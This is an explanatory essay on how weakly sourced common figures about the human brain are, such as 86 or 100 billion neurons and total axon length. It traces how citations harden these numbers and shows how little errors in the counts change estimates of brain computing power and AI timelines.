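The middle column uses the textbook mouse density. The low density comes from the human sample, assuming its axons average 0.5 micrometres thick and its dendrites 1 micrometre. The high density is the adjusted layer 3 value from Turegano-Lopez and colleagues. These limits are judgements about which inputs are plausible and do not form a confidence interval.

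The total depends most on the length of axon in a cubic millimetre of human cortex. Changing that length by 1 kilometre changes the total for a man by 514,000 kilometres, which is more than the length given for all the granule cells in the middle column and about four times the length of the myelinated fibre. Nobody has published a well-tested value for this axon length in people.

The AI Impacts total of 850,000 kilometres falls below the range. Even with the low values for the cerebellum and the myelinated fibres, the cortex could contain only about 1 kilometre of fibre per cubic millimetre to give that total. If a third of that were dendrite, the axons in the human sample would have to average almost 0.9 micrometres thick to fill the space they do, three times as thick as in the mouse. The lowest synapse-based estimate implies something like this, so the AI Impacts total isn't impossible,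 but it requires the least likely combination of inputs.

Myelinated fibres of the cerebrum also make up a smaller share of the revised totals, at 4 to 6% compared with 20% in the original estimate. Much of the axon in grey matter consists of the end branches of neurons whose cell bodies are far away, so it would be misleading to call the other 95% or so "short-range".

The totals leave out axons without myelin in the white matter, most of the white matter of the cerebellum, and the smaller types of cerebellar neuron. They also leave out the deep structures of the cerebrum and the brainstem. AI Impacts ignored these because the cortex and cerebellum have about 99% of the neurons, but a region with few neurons can still contain a lot of fibre. These structures weigh about 121 grams. If half of that were grey matter as dense in fibre as mouse cortex, they would add around 270,000 kilometres.

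### From 100,000 miles to millions of miles

Popular accounts give a wide range of totals, usually in miles and without a reference. The smallest, 100,000 miles, is also the best sourced. The blog post *100,000 miles of Brain Wiring* (Taylor, 2016) repeats it from an article by Carl Zimmer in *National Geographic*. It equals 161,000 kilometres, which falls within the Danish range for myelinated fibre at age 20, so it almost certainly came from the Danish data. The post limits the figure to white matter in its text but not in its title.

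BioNumbers cites two publications by Pakkenberg's group for the Danish range and quotes a 2005 article by Drachman that repeats the numbers, so a reader can trace the range back to measurements of actual brains.

RealClearScience's *Why Brain Wrinkles and Folds Matter* (2021) gives a figure of "several hundred thousand miles of axon fibers". This may be based on the AI Impacts estimate of 850,000 kilometres (about 530,000 miles), but the article cites no source, and that estimate includes dendrites as well as axons.

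The largest figure, "millions of miles of axons", comes from *Special Delivery*, an editorial by Aberlin in *The Scientist* that also names no source. Without dendrites, the middle column of the revised table totals about 2.6 million kilometres, or 1.6 million miles, and the high column roughly 2.5 million miles. "Millions" is therefore possible if the cortex is near the upper end of the range. This is the vaguest of the popular figures, but it may be closer to the truth for the whole brain than the one that can be traced to a measurement, because that measurement covered only the myelinated fibres.

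## Why are the sources so weak?

Researchers have measured most of these quantities in very few brains, or in none, and writers then repeat the figures without saying so. The difficulty of the laboratory work can explain why a study has only four brains, but not why writers leave out the sample size, since they could easily add "in four men" to the number.

### Hard work and scarce tissue

A brain is suitable for the isotropic fractionator only if it reaches the laboratory quickly. Azevedo and colleagues kept the bodies at 4°C, removed the brains within 24 hours of death and put them in fixative at once. They considered it critical to stop fixation before 48 hours so that the antibody could still recognise NeuN, the protein that marks neurons. They also needed the relatives' consent.

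One team working full time, at four to six weeks per brain, could count about ten brains a year. Labour alone therefore doesn't explain why no further whole-brain count seems to have appeared since 2013, especially as Castro-Fonseca and colleagues dissolved cortex from 43 people. Ben Barres, the glia specialist at Stanford, wanted somebody to stain whole brains with nearly every known cell marker and count the cells section by section. He told Scientific American that the tools already existed and only money and time were missing.

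A shortage of human tissue is probably not the main cause, because researchers haven't counted the mouse brain thoroughly either, and mice are easy to obtain. According to *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain*, a century of cell counting had produced neuron counts for only about 4% of the regions in the Allen Brain Atlas, a standard map of the mouse brain. Most researchers had counted large regions without dividing them up, or had returned to favourites such as the hippocampus. The 4% is a share of named regions, not of brain volume, so it makes the gap look larger than it is.

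### Nobody needed the total

Goriely points out that no medical decision depends on how many neurons a person has. By contrast, doctors measure red blood cells because an abnormal count is a sign of anaemia and other conditions, so researchers have studied the normal variation in detail. Goriely adds that most papers that give the neuron count in their introduction never use it again, and admits that his own papers have opened with it. He doesn't say how many papers he checked, so his claim about most papers is an informed impression.

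*Questioning Big Round Numbers* (2014), a Macmillan Learning blog post for psychology teachers, looks for a better estimate than 100 billion neurons, while conceding that the number doesn't affect our understanding of the brain. Gabrielle de Courten-Myers, a researcher who replied by e-mail, had estimated 23 billion neurons in the male cortex from 30 samples from each of six males aged 12 to 24. She had no data for the rest of the brain and could only guess at a total of about 40 billion. That leaves 17 billion neurons outside the cortex, a quarter of what Azevedo and colleagues counted in the cerebellum alone.

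Researchers did count when a medical question called for numbers. The women's whole-brain counts came out of research on Alzheimer's disease, and the Danish researchers measured myelinated fibres to study ageing, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's. But such studies compare two groups, usually in a particular region. A method that loses a tenth of the nuclei in both patients and controls will still find the right percentage difference, so researchers are under little pressure to get the absolute number right.

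The same is true of wiring. McCaslin, who added up the fibre for AI Impacts, suggested three reasons why the numbers were so hard to find: cells are difficult to study in such detail, neuroscientists are busy with how the brain works and with disease, and nobody had a good argument for wanting to know something like the full length of a Purkinje cell's dendrites. AI Impacts wanted the numbers because it was asking how big an obstacle moving information around would be for machines once computation was no longer the problem, but most neuroscientists aren't trying to build a brain. McCaslin thought the third reason was perhaps the simplest explanation. It also fits the evidence best, because it accounts for the gaps in the data on mice too.

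### How a number hardens

Lack of demand explains why measurements are missing, but not why textbooks stated the numbers as facts. Daisy Yuhas and Ferris Jabr had made the same mistake in an earlier instalment of their Scientific American series, where they followed a leading textbook and wrote that glia outnumber neurons by as much as 50 to one. After two readers objected on Twitter, they searched the literature and found no study that directly supported even ten to one for the whole human brain. The neuroscientist Claus Hilgetag had also searched without success, and a colleague of his vaguely remembered hearing that the ratio began as a misremembered detail from a conference talk.

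Academic writers don't have to give a source for common knowledge, so a number can lose its reference once enough people have repeated it, and its familiarity can then be mistaken for evidence. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Shades of grey in academic citation practice* (2016) explains how this happens, using the main example from Ole Bjørn Rekdal's 2014 article on academic urban legends. In 1995 K. Sune Larsson wrote in a medical journal that spinach owed its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point, and cited a 1981 article by T. J. Hamblin. Someone repeating the story can cite Larsson, which hides that he was only passing it on. They can copy the reference to Hamblin without reading him. They can also add several recent books and articles that all lead back to the same sentence in Hamblin.

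Hamblin gave no reference, name or date by which anyone could check the decimal point story. It may be untrue, yet several books now repeat it without a reference. The story was meant to correct an older myth, which shows that corrections need checking as much as the claims they replace. *How click-bait was transformed into "fact" through poor academic referencing practices* (2025) lists similar legends, including the belief that a very large share of academic articles is never cited.

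*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced how one medical claim gained authority through citations. The claim was that β-amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg mapped the 675 citations that 242 PubMed papers discussing the claim used to support their statements. Of the citations to the main experimental evidence, 94% went to four papers whose data supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and 6% went to six papers whose data weakened or refuted it.

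Reviews multiplied the effect. Between 1996 and 2007, supporting citations grew sevenfold, but chains of supporting citations grew 777-fold, because every paper that cites a review also connects to all the chains behind it. One review with no data of its own lay on 63% of the chains. Citations also dropped caveats. Researchers had suggested that the protein might build up before other damage appeared, and later papers cited this as an established fact. Of the 37 citations for that point, nine led to papers that hadn't mentioned the order of events.

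Greenberg also tested whether the selective citing mattered. He simulated a network in which every paper that cited evidence for the claim also cited the comparable evidence against it. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers ranked among the field's authoritative papers.

To measure how common citation errors are, researchers take a sample of statements with references and check each against its source. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such studies covering about 32,000 statements. The source didn't properly support the statement in 16.9% of cases (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0%), and 8.0% of statements were serious misrepresentations. A typical minor error was "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In 5.3% of cases, the source was only repeating someone else's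 finding. The rates haven't improved since the 1980s.

The percentage depends on whether one counts references or statements. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, reported 25.4%, but some of the underlying studies gave only the number of references, and one reference can support several statements. Adjusting for this lowers the figure from the same studies to 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* makes a similar adjustment and reports 14.5%.

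Even a modest error rate adds up along a chain. If each step has an 8% chance of a serious error, and the errors are independent, the chance that a claim survives five steps is

0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66,

so about a third of such claims would arrive seriously distorted. This is only an illustration, since some fields and some claims attract more checking than others. None of the 46 studies looked for statements that should have had a reference and didn't, which was the main fault with 100 billion.

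### Has 86 billion repeated the pattern?

Goriely thinks 86 billion is probably the most cited number about the brain. He says the 2009 paper by Azevedo and colleagues has more than 3,000 citations (a copy of the publisher's page shows 1,530, but such totals depend on the database and the date). The figure comes from the brains of four men, and Azevedo and colleagues didn't publish the individual counts. Goriely says requests for those counts went unanswered, but his is the only account of this, and his article came out 15 years after the paper.

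However, the most important difference between the two figures is that 86 billion, unlike 100 billion, is based on a count. The method is public, and at least seven research teams in the United States, Europe and Asia had used it by the time Scientific American described it. Azevedo and colleagues also published the standard deviation and the lowest and highest counts, and their abstract attributes the average to the "adult male human brain". Without these details, Goriely could not have calculated how little can be concluded from four brains.

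Writers soon began to drop the caveats. Azevedo and colleagues omit "male" in their own discussion section, where they refer to an average of 86 billion neurons "in the human brain". Gawrylewski's "upward of 86 billion" (2026) turns the average into a minimum, although seven of the nine adults whose neurons researchers have counted had fewer. There may also be citation bias. The women's average of 67 billion comes from the same method and a slightly larger sample, so writers who give only 86 billion ignore half of the evidence.

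Nobody seems to have mapped these citations as Greenberg did for β-amyloid, but it would be feasible. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* maps the citations for two claims, one about food and one about water, in networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. It calculates how many citation chains end in a document that gives no source or doesn't contain the claim.

The older number hasn't disappeared either. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) still uses "nearly 100 billion neurons". Publishing a correction often has little effect. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles that cited one of three papers written to expose a scientific myth. Of these, 468 (76%) affirmed the myth and only 40 opposed it. The 2009 paper has been far more successful, perhaps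 because it gave writers a replacement number.

Goriely accepts that this usually does little harm. He worries more that researchers have used the count to derive rules relating neuron numbers to body weight, and that others then apply those rules elsewhere.

### Grading the common figures

In the table, "good" means several independent laboratories have measured the quantity in people and roughly agree. "Fair" means one laboratory, or closely related ones, measured it in people. "Weak" means the figure depends on data from other species or on guesses, and "none" means no known measurement supports it.

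| Figure | Direct measurement? | Human brains | Independent laboratories | Species | Extrapolation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion neurons | No | 0 | 0 | None | Unknown | None |
| 86 billion neurons | Yes | 4 | 1 | Human | Small liquid samples to whole brains; four men to everyone | Fair |
| 16 billion neurons in the cortex | Yes | 4 | 1 (another found more) | Human | The same | Fair |
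| Ten glia per neuron | Not for the whole brain | 0 | 0 | Human | Probably one region to the whole brain | None |
| About one non-neuronal cell per neuron | Yes | 4, and more for the cortex | 1, and several for the cortex | Human | Four men to everyone | Good for the cortex, fair for the whole |
| 150,000–180,000 km of myelinated fibre | Yes | 36 | 1 | Human | 300–400 fibres to a whole brain; trend line to age 20 | Fair |
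| 4 km of axon per mm³ of cortex | Yes, in animals | 0 | Several | Mainly mouse | Mouse to human | Weak |
| 850,000 km of fibre in total | Only the myelinated part | 36 for that part | 1 for that part | Human and mouse | Incomplete or animal neurons, multiplied by cell counts | Weak |
| Millions of miles of axon | No | 0 | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | None |

The ratio of glia to neurons in the cortex is the best supported because different groups, using different methods, keep getting similar results. Azevedo and colleagues cite two earlier studies of human cortex that found between 1.2 and 1.65 glia per neuron, which fits their own result and the direct count in *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*.

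### What good practice looks like

Publishing the count for each brain takes almost no effort once the work is done. Lent shared the women's counts and brain weights, but Goriely could reconstruct the men's counts only because there were no more than four men. Nobody can reconstruct the men's brain weights, because the paper gives only their average and standard deviation. It could have listed each man's count and brain weight in a table with four rows.

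Writers can also replace "86 billion" with a range and say whose brains it describes, as in "between 62 and 95 billion in the nine adults counted so far". Readers then can't mistake the figure for a property of every human brain.

The thesis *Quantitative Studies Defining the Cellular Composition of the Human Brain* describes a conflict between new measurements of glia and the numbers that all the major textbooks presented as common knowledge. The first step was to check whether the old and new counting methods gave different results. The results didn't differ enough to explain the conflict, so the next step was to search the literature for the source of the wrong numbers.

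Curated databases make such searches much shorter. BioNumbers lists a species and a source for each value, so a reader can find out within minutes that a fibre density comes from mice. But its link for 100 billion neurons leads to a study of the cortex alone. *Micropublications* proposes a data format in which authors cite a particular claim instead of a whole article and connect it to the data and methods behind it. Anyone who came across "86 billion" could then trace it directly to the four brains it was based on.

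## How much do errors in the counts change estimates of the brain's computing power?

People who compare brains with computers multiply the number of neurons by other quantities to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain. The usual unit is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Changing the neuron count from 100 billion to 86 billion lowers such an estimate by 14%, while other inputs are uncertain by factors of ten or more.

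### Counting signals

A neuron signals by firing, which means sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along its axon to its synapses. The usual formula counts the spikes that arrive at synapses and allots some operations to each:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × firing rate × operations per signal.

The firing rate is the average number of spikes per neuron per second. In 1999 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and let every connection make 200 calculations per second:

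100 billion × 1,000 × 200 × 1 = 2 × 10¹⁶.

Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) reviewed this and many similar estimates. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. The table rebuilds six of the estimates he collected, by Ralph Merkle, Robert Freitas, Nick Bostrom, Kurzweil, Rahul Sarpeshkar and Max Tegmark, and adds Carlsmith's own range for signals at synapses. Some of the earlier writers counted bits or "calculations" instead of FLOP, so the results are only roughly comparable.

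| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 1/64 (one bit of a 64-bit number) | about 10¹² |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 (bits) | about 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 | about 50 | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ |
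| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 0.1–1 | 1–100 | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |

Kurzweil's result falls within Carlsmith's range, but his firing rate is 200 times Carlsmith's maximum, and his other two inputs are at Carlsmith's minimums. With one spike per second, the same calculation gives 10¹⁴. An arithmetic mistake can also change an estimate more than an error in the neuron count does. In 1990 the engineer Carver Mead multiplied 10¹⁶ synapses by ten pulses per second and reported 10¹⁶ operations per second instead of 10¹⁷. Carlsmith noticed that something seemed wrong with the estimate.

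Carlsmith says the brain has "around 100 billion neurons" and quotes Azevedo and colleagues' figure of 86.1 billion in a note. This rounding is reasonable in a calculation with a range of four powers of ten.

### Where 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses come from

The usual range for the number of synapses comes partly from the unsourced neuron count. Carlsmith quotes the 2013 edition of *Principles of Neural Science*, which states that an average neuron "forms and receives" 1,000 to 10,000 connections and that the brain "thus" has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Getting that range requires multiplying the connections per neuron by 100 billion neurons.

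The wording also allows each synapse to be counted twice, once for the neuron that sends the signal and once for the neuron that receives it. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, therefore halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron, but Kurzweil and Tegmark don't. Whether halving is right depends on what the original figure for synapses per neuron counted. This factor of two is as large as the whole disagreement about the number of neurons.

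Actual measurements start from the density of synapses. Most synapses are 0.2 to 0.5 micrometres across, so counting them takes an electron microscope, and they begin to decay soon after death. In 2001 Tang, Nyengaard and two colleagues counted them in the neocortex of five young men, using the disector, the same counting rule that stereologists use for cells. They multiplied the density in each lobe by the lobe's volume. Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019), in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, list the values:

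| Lobe | Volume | Synapses | Synapses per mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 239 cm³ | 58.9 trillion | 246 million |
| Parietal | 149 cm³ | 41.5 trillion | 279 million |
| Temporal | 133 cm³ | 42.0 trillion | 316 million |
| Occipital | 69 cm³ | 22.0 trillion | 319 million |
| Whole neocortex | 590 cm³ | 164 trillion | 278 million |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Pakkenberg and her colleagues later gave a rounder total of 150 trillion. The two papers share authors, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

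Densities measured by other groups differ far more than densities in different lobes do. The next table lists densities for human temporal cortex only. Its last column shows the total each would give for the 514,000 cubic millimetres of cortex in Danish men, if the whole cortex had that density.

| Source | Synapses per mm³ | Implied total for the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues | 150 million | 77 trillion |
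| Tang, Nyengaard and two colleagues, 2001 | 316 million | 162 trillion |
| *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization* (mainly excitatory synapses) | 423 million | 217 trillion |
| *Of mice and men* | 1,180 million | 607 trillion |

The lowest synapse density was measured in surgical tissue, so decay after death can't explain it, though the shortage of neurons in that sample might explain some of the difference. Even the highest density gives well under 10¹⁵ synapses for the cortex, and the lowest gives less than 10¹⁴.

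### The neuron count can cancel out

The average number of synapses per cortical neuron is the 164 trillion synapses divided by the number of neurons, so it depends on which neuron count one uses. The average is about 6,900 with 24 billion neurons, the top of the range that Martins and colleagues list, about 10,000 with the 16 billion of Azevedo and colleagues, and about 16,000 with the 10 billion that Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found in grey matter. Multiplying each average by the neuron count used to calculate it gives 164 trillion again.

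An error in the number of cortical neurons therefore has no effect on the total if the same number is used in both steps. It does affect the total when somebody multiplies an average from one study by a neuron count from another. For example, 16,000 synapses per neuron times 24 billion neurons is 384 trillion synapses, more than twice what anyone in that chain measured.

The average number of synapses per neuron can also be misleading. Nowinski cites a study by DeFelipe that found almost 30,000 synapses per neuron in small columns of cortex, but about 100,000 in the outermost layer, where the columns had only five neurons. Most of the synapses in that layer must belong to dendrites that reach up from cells below, so dividing by the number of neurons in the layer is a poor guide to how many synapses any one cell has.

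### One average for all neurons misleads

Applying the cortical average of 6,900 synapses per neuron to the whole brain causes a larger error. It gives about 590 trillion synapses for 86 billion neurons. That is 2.5 times the 242 trillion that Martins and colleagues give, which comes from an earlier estimate that treated the brain's regions separately.

Most neurons are granule cells, whose few short dendrites each end in a single claw. If every dendrite receives one input, the 69 billion granule cells have 200 to 300 billion inputs in total, which is about 0.2% of the number of synapses in the neocortex.

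Granule cells have few inputs but may have many outputs, and those synapses belong in the total too. If the 6-millimetre crossbar of a granule cell's axon formed synapses as often as the mouse cortical axons described earlier, once every 4.5 to 7.6 micrometres, it would have about 800 to 1,300 of them, or 54 to 92 trillion for all granule cells. If the 28 million Purkinje cells received all of those, each would have two to three million inputs. That seems too many even if smaller neurons receive some of them, so 54 to 92 trillion is better read as an upper limit.

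If the brain has 242 trillion synapses in total, 78 trillion of them, about a third, are outside the neocortex. Most synapses are therefore in the neocortex, but saying that cerebellar neurons have "a few inputs each" isn't enough to justify ignoring the cerebellum.

A better formula adds up the regions:

operations per second = operations per signal × (S₁r₁ + S₂r₂ + S₃r₃ + …),

where S is the number of synapses in a region and r is the average rate at which signals reach them. This version needs no neuron count if somebody has measured the synapses directly.

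The dispute about the cerebellum also matters little here. Stereology gives 32 billion more cerebellar neurons than the isotropic fractionator. With four inputs each, the extra neurons would add 0.13 trillion synapses, less than 0.1% of the total. Even with 1,300 outputs each, they would add only 42 trillion, or 17%.

### Errors in powers of ten

When inputs are multiplied, their errors are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale:

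log F = log N + log s + log r + log c.

F is the result, N the number of neurons, s the synapses per neuron, r the firing rate and c the operations per signal. On this logarithmic scale, a factor of ten counts as 1 and a factor of two as 0.3. Replacing 100 billion neurons with 86 billion counts as log(100/86) = 0.07. The table gives the distance on this scale between the lowest and highest values of each input.

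| Input | Values compared | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, old and new figure | 100 or 86 billion | 0.07 |
| Neurons, full spread of counts | 62 to 120 billion | 0.3 |
| Synapses, counted from one side or both | half or all | 0.3 |
| Synapses per mm³ of temporal cortex | 150 million to 1.18 billion | 0.9 |
| Synapses per neuron, textbook range | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 |
| Firing rate, Carlsmith's range | 0.1 to 1 per second | 1 |
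| Firing rate, including Kurzweil's | 0.1 to 200 per second | 3.3 |
| Operations per signal, Carlsmith's range | 1 to 100 | 2 |
| Operations per signal, including Kurzweil's later estimate | 1 to 1,000 | 3 |

If the errors are independent and the ranges are equally cautious, the combined spread is the square root of the sum of the squares. With 0.3 for neurons, 1 for synapses per neuron, 1 for the firing rate and 2 for operations per signal, that is

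√(0.3² + 1² + 1² + 2²) = 2.47.

A perfect neuron count would reduce the combined uncertainty to √(1² + 1² + 2²) = 2.45 powers of ten, a drop of less than 1%. Adding the ranges instead, to find the extreme cases, gives 4.3 powers of ten with the uncertainty in the neuron count and 4 without it.

### How often neurons fire

Energy use gives the best evidence on the firing rate. In 2003 Lennie calculated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. When he chose values that all understate the energy a spike uses, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. If 0.16 is right, Kurzweil's rate of 200 is more than 1,000 times too high.

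Recordings often suggest higher rates, and the experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use 1 to 10 spikes per second. But electrodes detect active cells more easily than silent ones, and one estimate is that more than 90% of neurons in the cat visual cortex rarely fire. Carlsmith gives most weight to evidence from the brain's energy use and uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, but allows that 10 is possible. Martins and colleagues report 4.31 × 10¹⁵ spikes per second across 242 trillion synapses, which implies about 18 per synapse per second, a hundred times Lennie's estimate.

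The energy limit also makes errors in the neuron count matter less. If the cortex has a fixed amount of energy for spikes, twice as many neurons can each fire only half as often, and the total number of spikes stays the same. The cancellation is only approximate, because neurons also use energy at rest. But raising the number of cortical neurons while leaving an energy-based firing rate unchanged implies more energy use than the brain can supply.

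### How much work is one signal?

The number of operations per signal is the hardest input to measure, because it depends on which details of a synapse matter for what the brain can do. Arguably, one operation is enough. An arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount called the synaptic weight, and a computer can represent that change with one addition. The computer doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't.

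Sarpeshkar includes more of the biology. The electrical effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and he allots 40 operations to that change, one to multiplication and at least ten to learning, for a total of about 50. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed 1,000, to cover complicated interactions among signals in the dendrites, which gave him 10¹⁹ operations per second. Carlsmith chose 100 as a high value to cover Sarpeshkar's estimate with a margin. His range of 1 to 100 reflects a judgement about models, so better counts of cells or synapses cannot narrow it.

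Some simulations update every synapse at every time step, usually once per millisecond, whether or not there has been a spike, so the firing rate doesn't affect the estimate. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the number of operations each update takes.

A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires, and here the neuron count enters directly. Carlsmith compares models of very different complexity, each applied to 100 billion neurons:

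| Model of one neuron | Operations | Total for 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 per millisecond | about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows electric currents through the cell membrane | 120 per 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Neural network trained by Beniaguev and colleagues to imitate a detailed model of one pyramidal cell | 10 million per millisecond | about 10²¹ FLOP/s |

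The choice of model changes the result by eight powers of ten. Carlsmith thinks a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron is probably more than the task needs, and uses 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for this part too.

The choice of which neurons to count affects the estimate more than the error in their total number. The model by Beniaguev and colleagues imitates a large cortical cell with an elaborate dendritic tree, and there is little reason to assign as much computation to a granule cell with four short dendrites. Applying the model only to the 16 billion neurons of the cortex lowers the last total to 1.6 × 10²⁰, a change of 0.8 powers of ten. Correcting the neuron count from 100 to 86 billion changes the estimate by 0.07 powers of ten.

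The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. The computing power needed to replace the worm's neurons was still unknown, even though the neuron count was exact.

### Estimates that avoid the neuron count

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need 10⁹ calculations per second to do what the retina does, and multiplied this by 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A factor like that can come from the relative sizes of the retina and the brain, without any count of neurons.

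Scaling by number of cells would give a lower estimate. The retina has about 100 million light-sensitive cells, and the brain's 86 billion neurons are 860 times that number, so Moravec's 10⁹ for the retina would become about 10¹² for the brain. Counting the retina's other cells as well would lower the estimate further. The choice of what to scale by changes the estimate by a factor of about 100, and neither choice shows that a piece of cortex does as much work as an equal piece of retina.

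The starting value is uncertain too. According to Carlsmith, recent neural networks that predict the firing of single cells, including cells in the retina, use roughly 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell. About a million cells send the retina's output to the brain. If each needed its own network, one retina would require 10¹³ FLOP/s even at the low end, 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, because a network that predicts a cell well may use far more computation than the cell's task requires.

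Kurzweil also scaled up from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum that took 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. He multiplied this by 100 billion neurons to get 10¹⁵ calculations per second. An error in the neuron count changes this estimate in proportion, but using 86 billion lowers it only to 8.6 × 10¹⁴.

An estimate by AI Impacts looks independent of the usual formula but uses most of it. It measures the brain in traversed edges per second, a benchmark of how fast a computer can follow the links in a network. Synapses play the part of links. The group's ranges of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second reproduce the published result:

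low: 1.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 = 0.18 × 10¹⁴ edges per second

high: 3.2 × 10¹⁴ × 2 = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ edges per second.

To convert edges per second into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared a small number of computers and found about 1.7 billion edges per second for every trillion FLOP/s. At that ratio, nearly 600 operations per edge, the estimate for the brain is roughly 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is higher than most of Carlsmith's range because of the ratio, which was measured on computers rather than the brain. Computers with a different balance between arithmetic and communication would give a different estimate. AI Impacts later warned that the networks in the benchmark may not closely resemble the brain's connections.

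Physics provides an upper limit that needs neither neurons nor synapses. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum of energy, k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Anders Sandberg published a limit of 1.6 × 10²² in 2016, but the minimum energy he gives is less than half of what the formula yields. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain requires exceeding such a limit, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

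### From brains to dates

Early forecasters such as Moravec and Kurzweil asked when computers would match the brain's estimated computing power, and argued separately that the software needed would follow. In 2020 a V100, a chip then common in AI research, performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. Matching Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s therefore took ten chips, or about $100,000. Correcting the neuron count would reduce the ten chips to 8.6, while his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is equivalent to between a tenth of a chip and a thousand chips.

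Training an AI system takes far more computation than using it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations for one picture but took 10¹⁹ to train. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated the computation needed for training in her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She used brain FLOP/s as a guide to how large a capable system might have to be, added several assumptions about how much training it would need, and estimated when somebody could afford it. Her median date for AI that would transform the world was around 2050.

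The simplest of her anchors is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations.

With 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion, and everything else the same, the estimate would fall from 10²⁴ to 8.6 × 10²³. Another anchor was the computation of all nervous systems over the history of evolution, which hardly depends on the number of neurons in one human brain.

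How far a correction moves the date depends on how fast affordable computation grows. If it doubles every D months, a requirement that falls by a factor of k arrives earlier by

D × log₂ k months.

Henry Markram, who led a large brain simulation project, assumed a doubling every 18 months. The table uses that pace and, for comparison, a much faster one.

| Change in the estimate | Doubling every 18 months | Tenfold growth each year |
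|---|---|---|
| 100 to 86 billion neurons | 4 months | 24 days |
| Full spread of neuron counts | 17 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 20 years | 4 years |

These shifts assume that the required computation is proportional to the number of neurons. Cotra averaged over several anchors and wide ranges, so the effect in her model would have been no larger and probably smaller. In 2022, for reasons unrelated to neuron counts, she moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040, a revision about thirty times as large as the first shift in the middle column.

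Developers' own figures are now a better guide than these forecasts to how much computation training takes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Outsiders had usually guessed too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter replied that the largest models may still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

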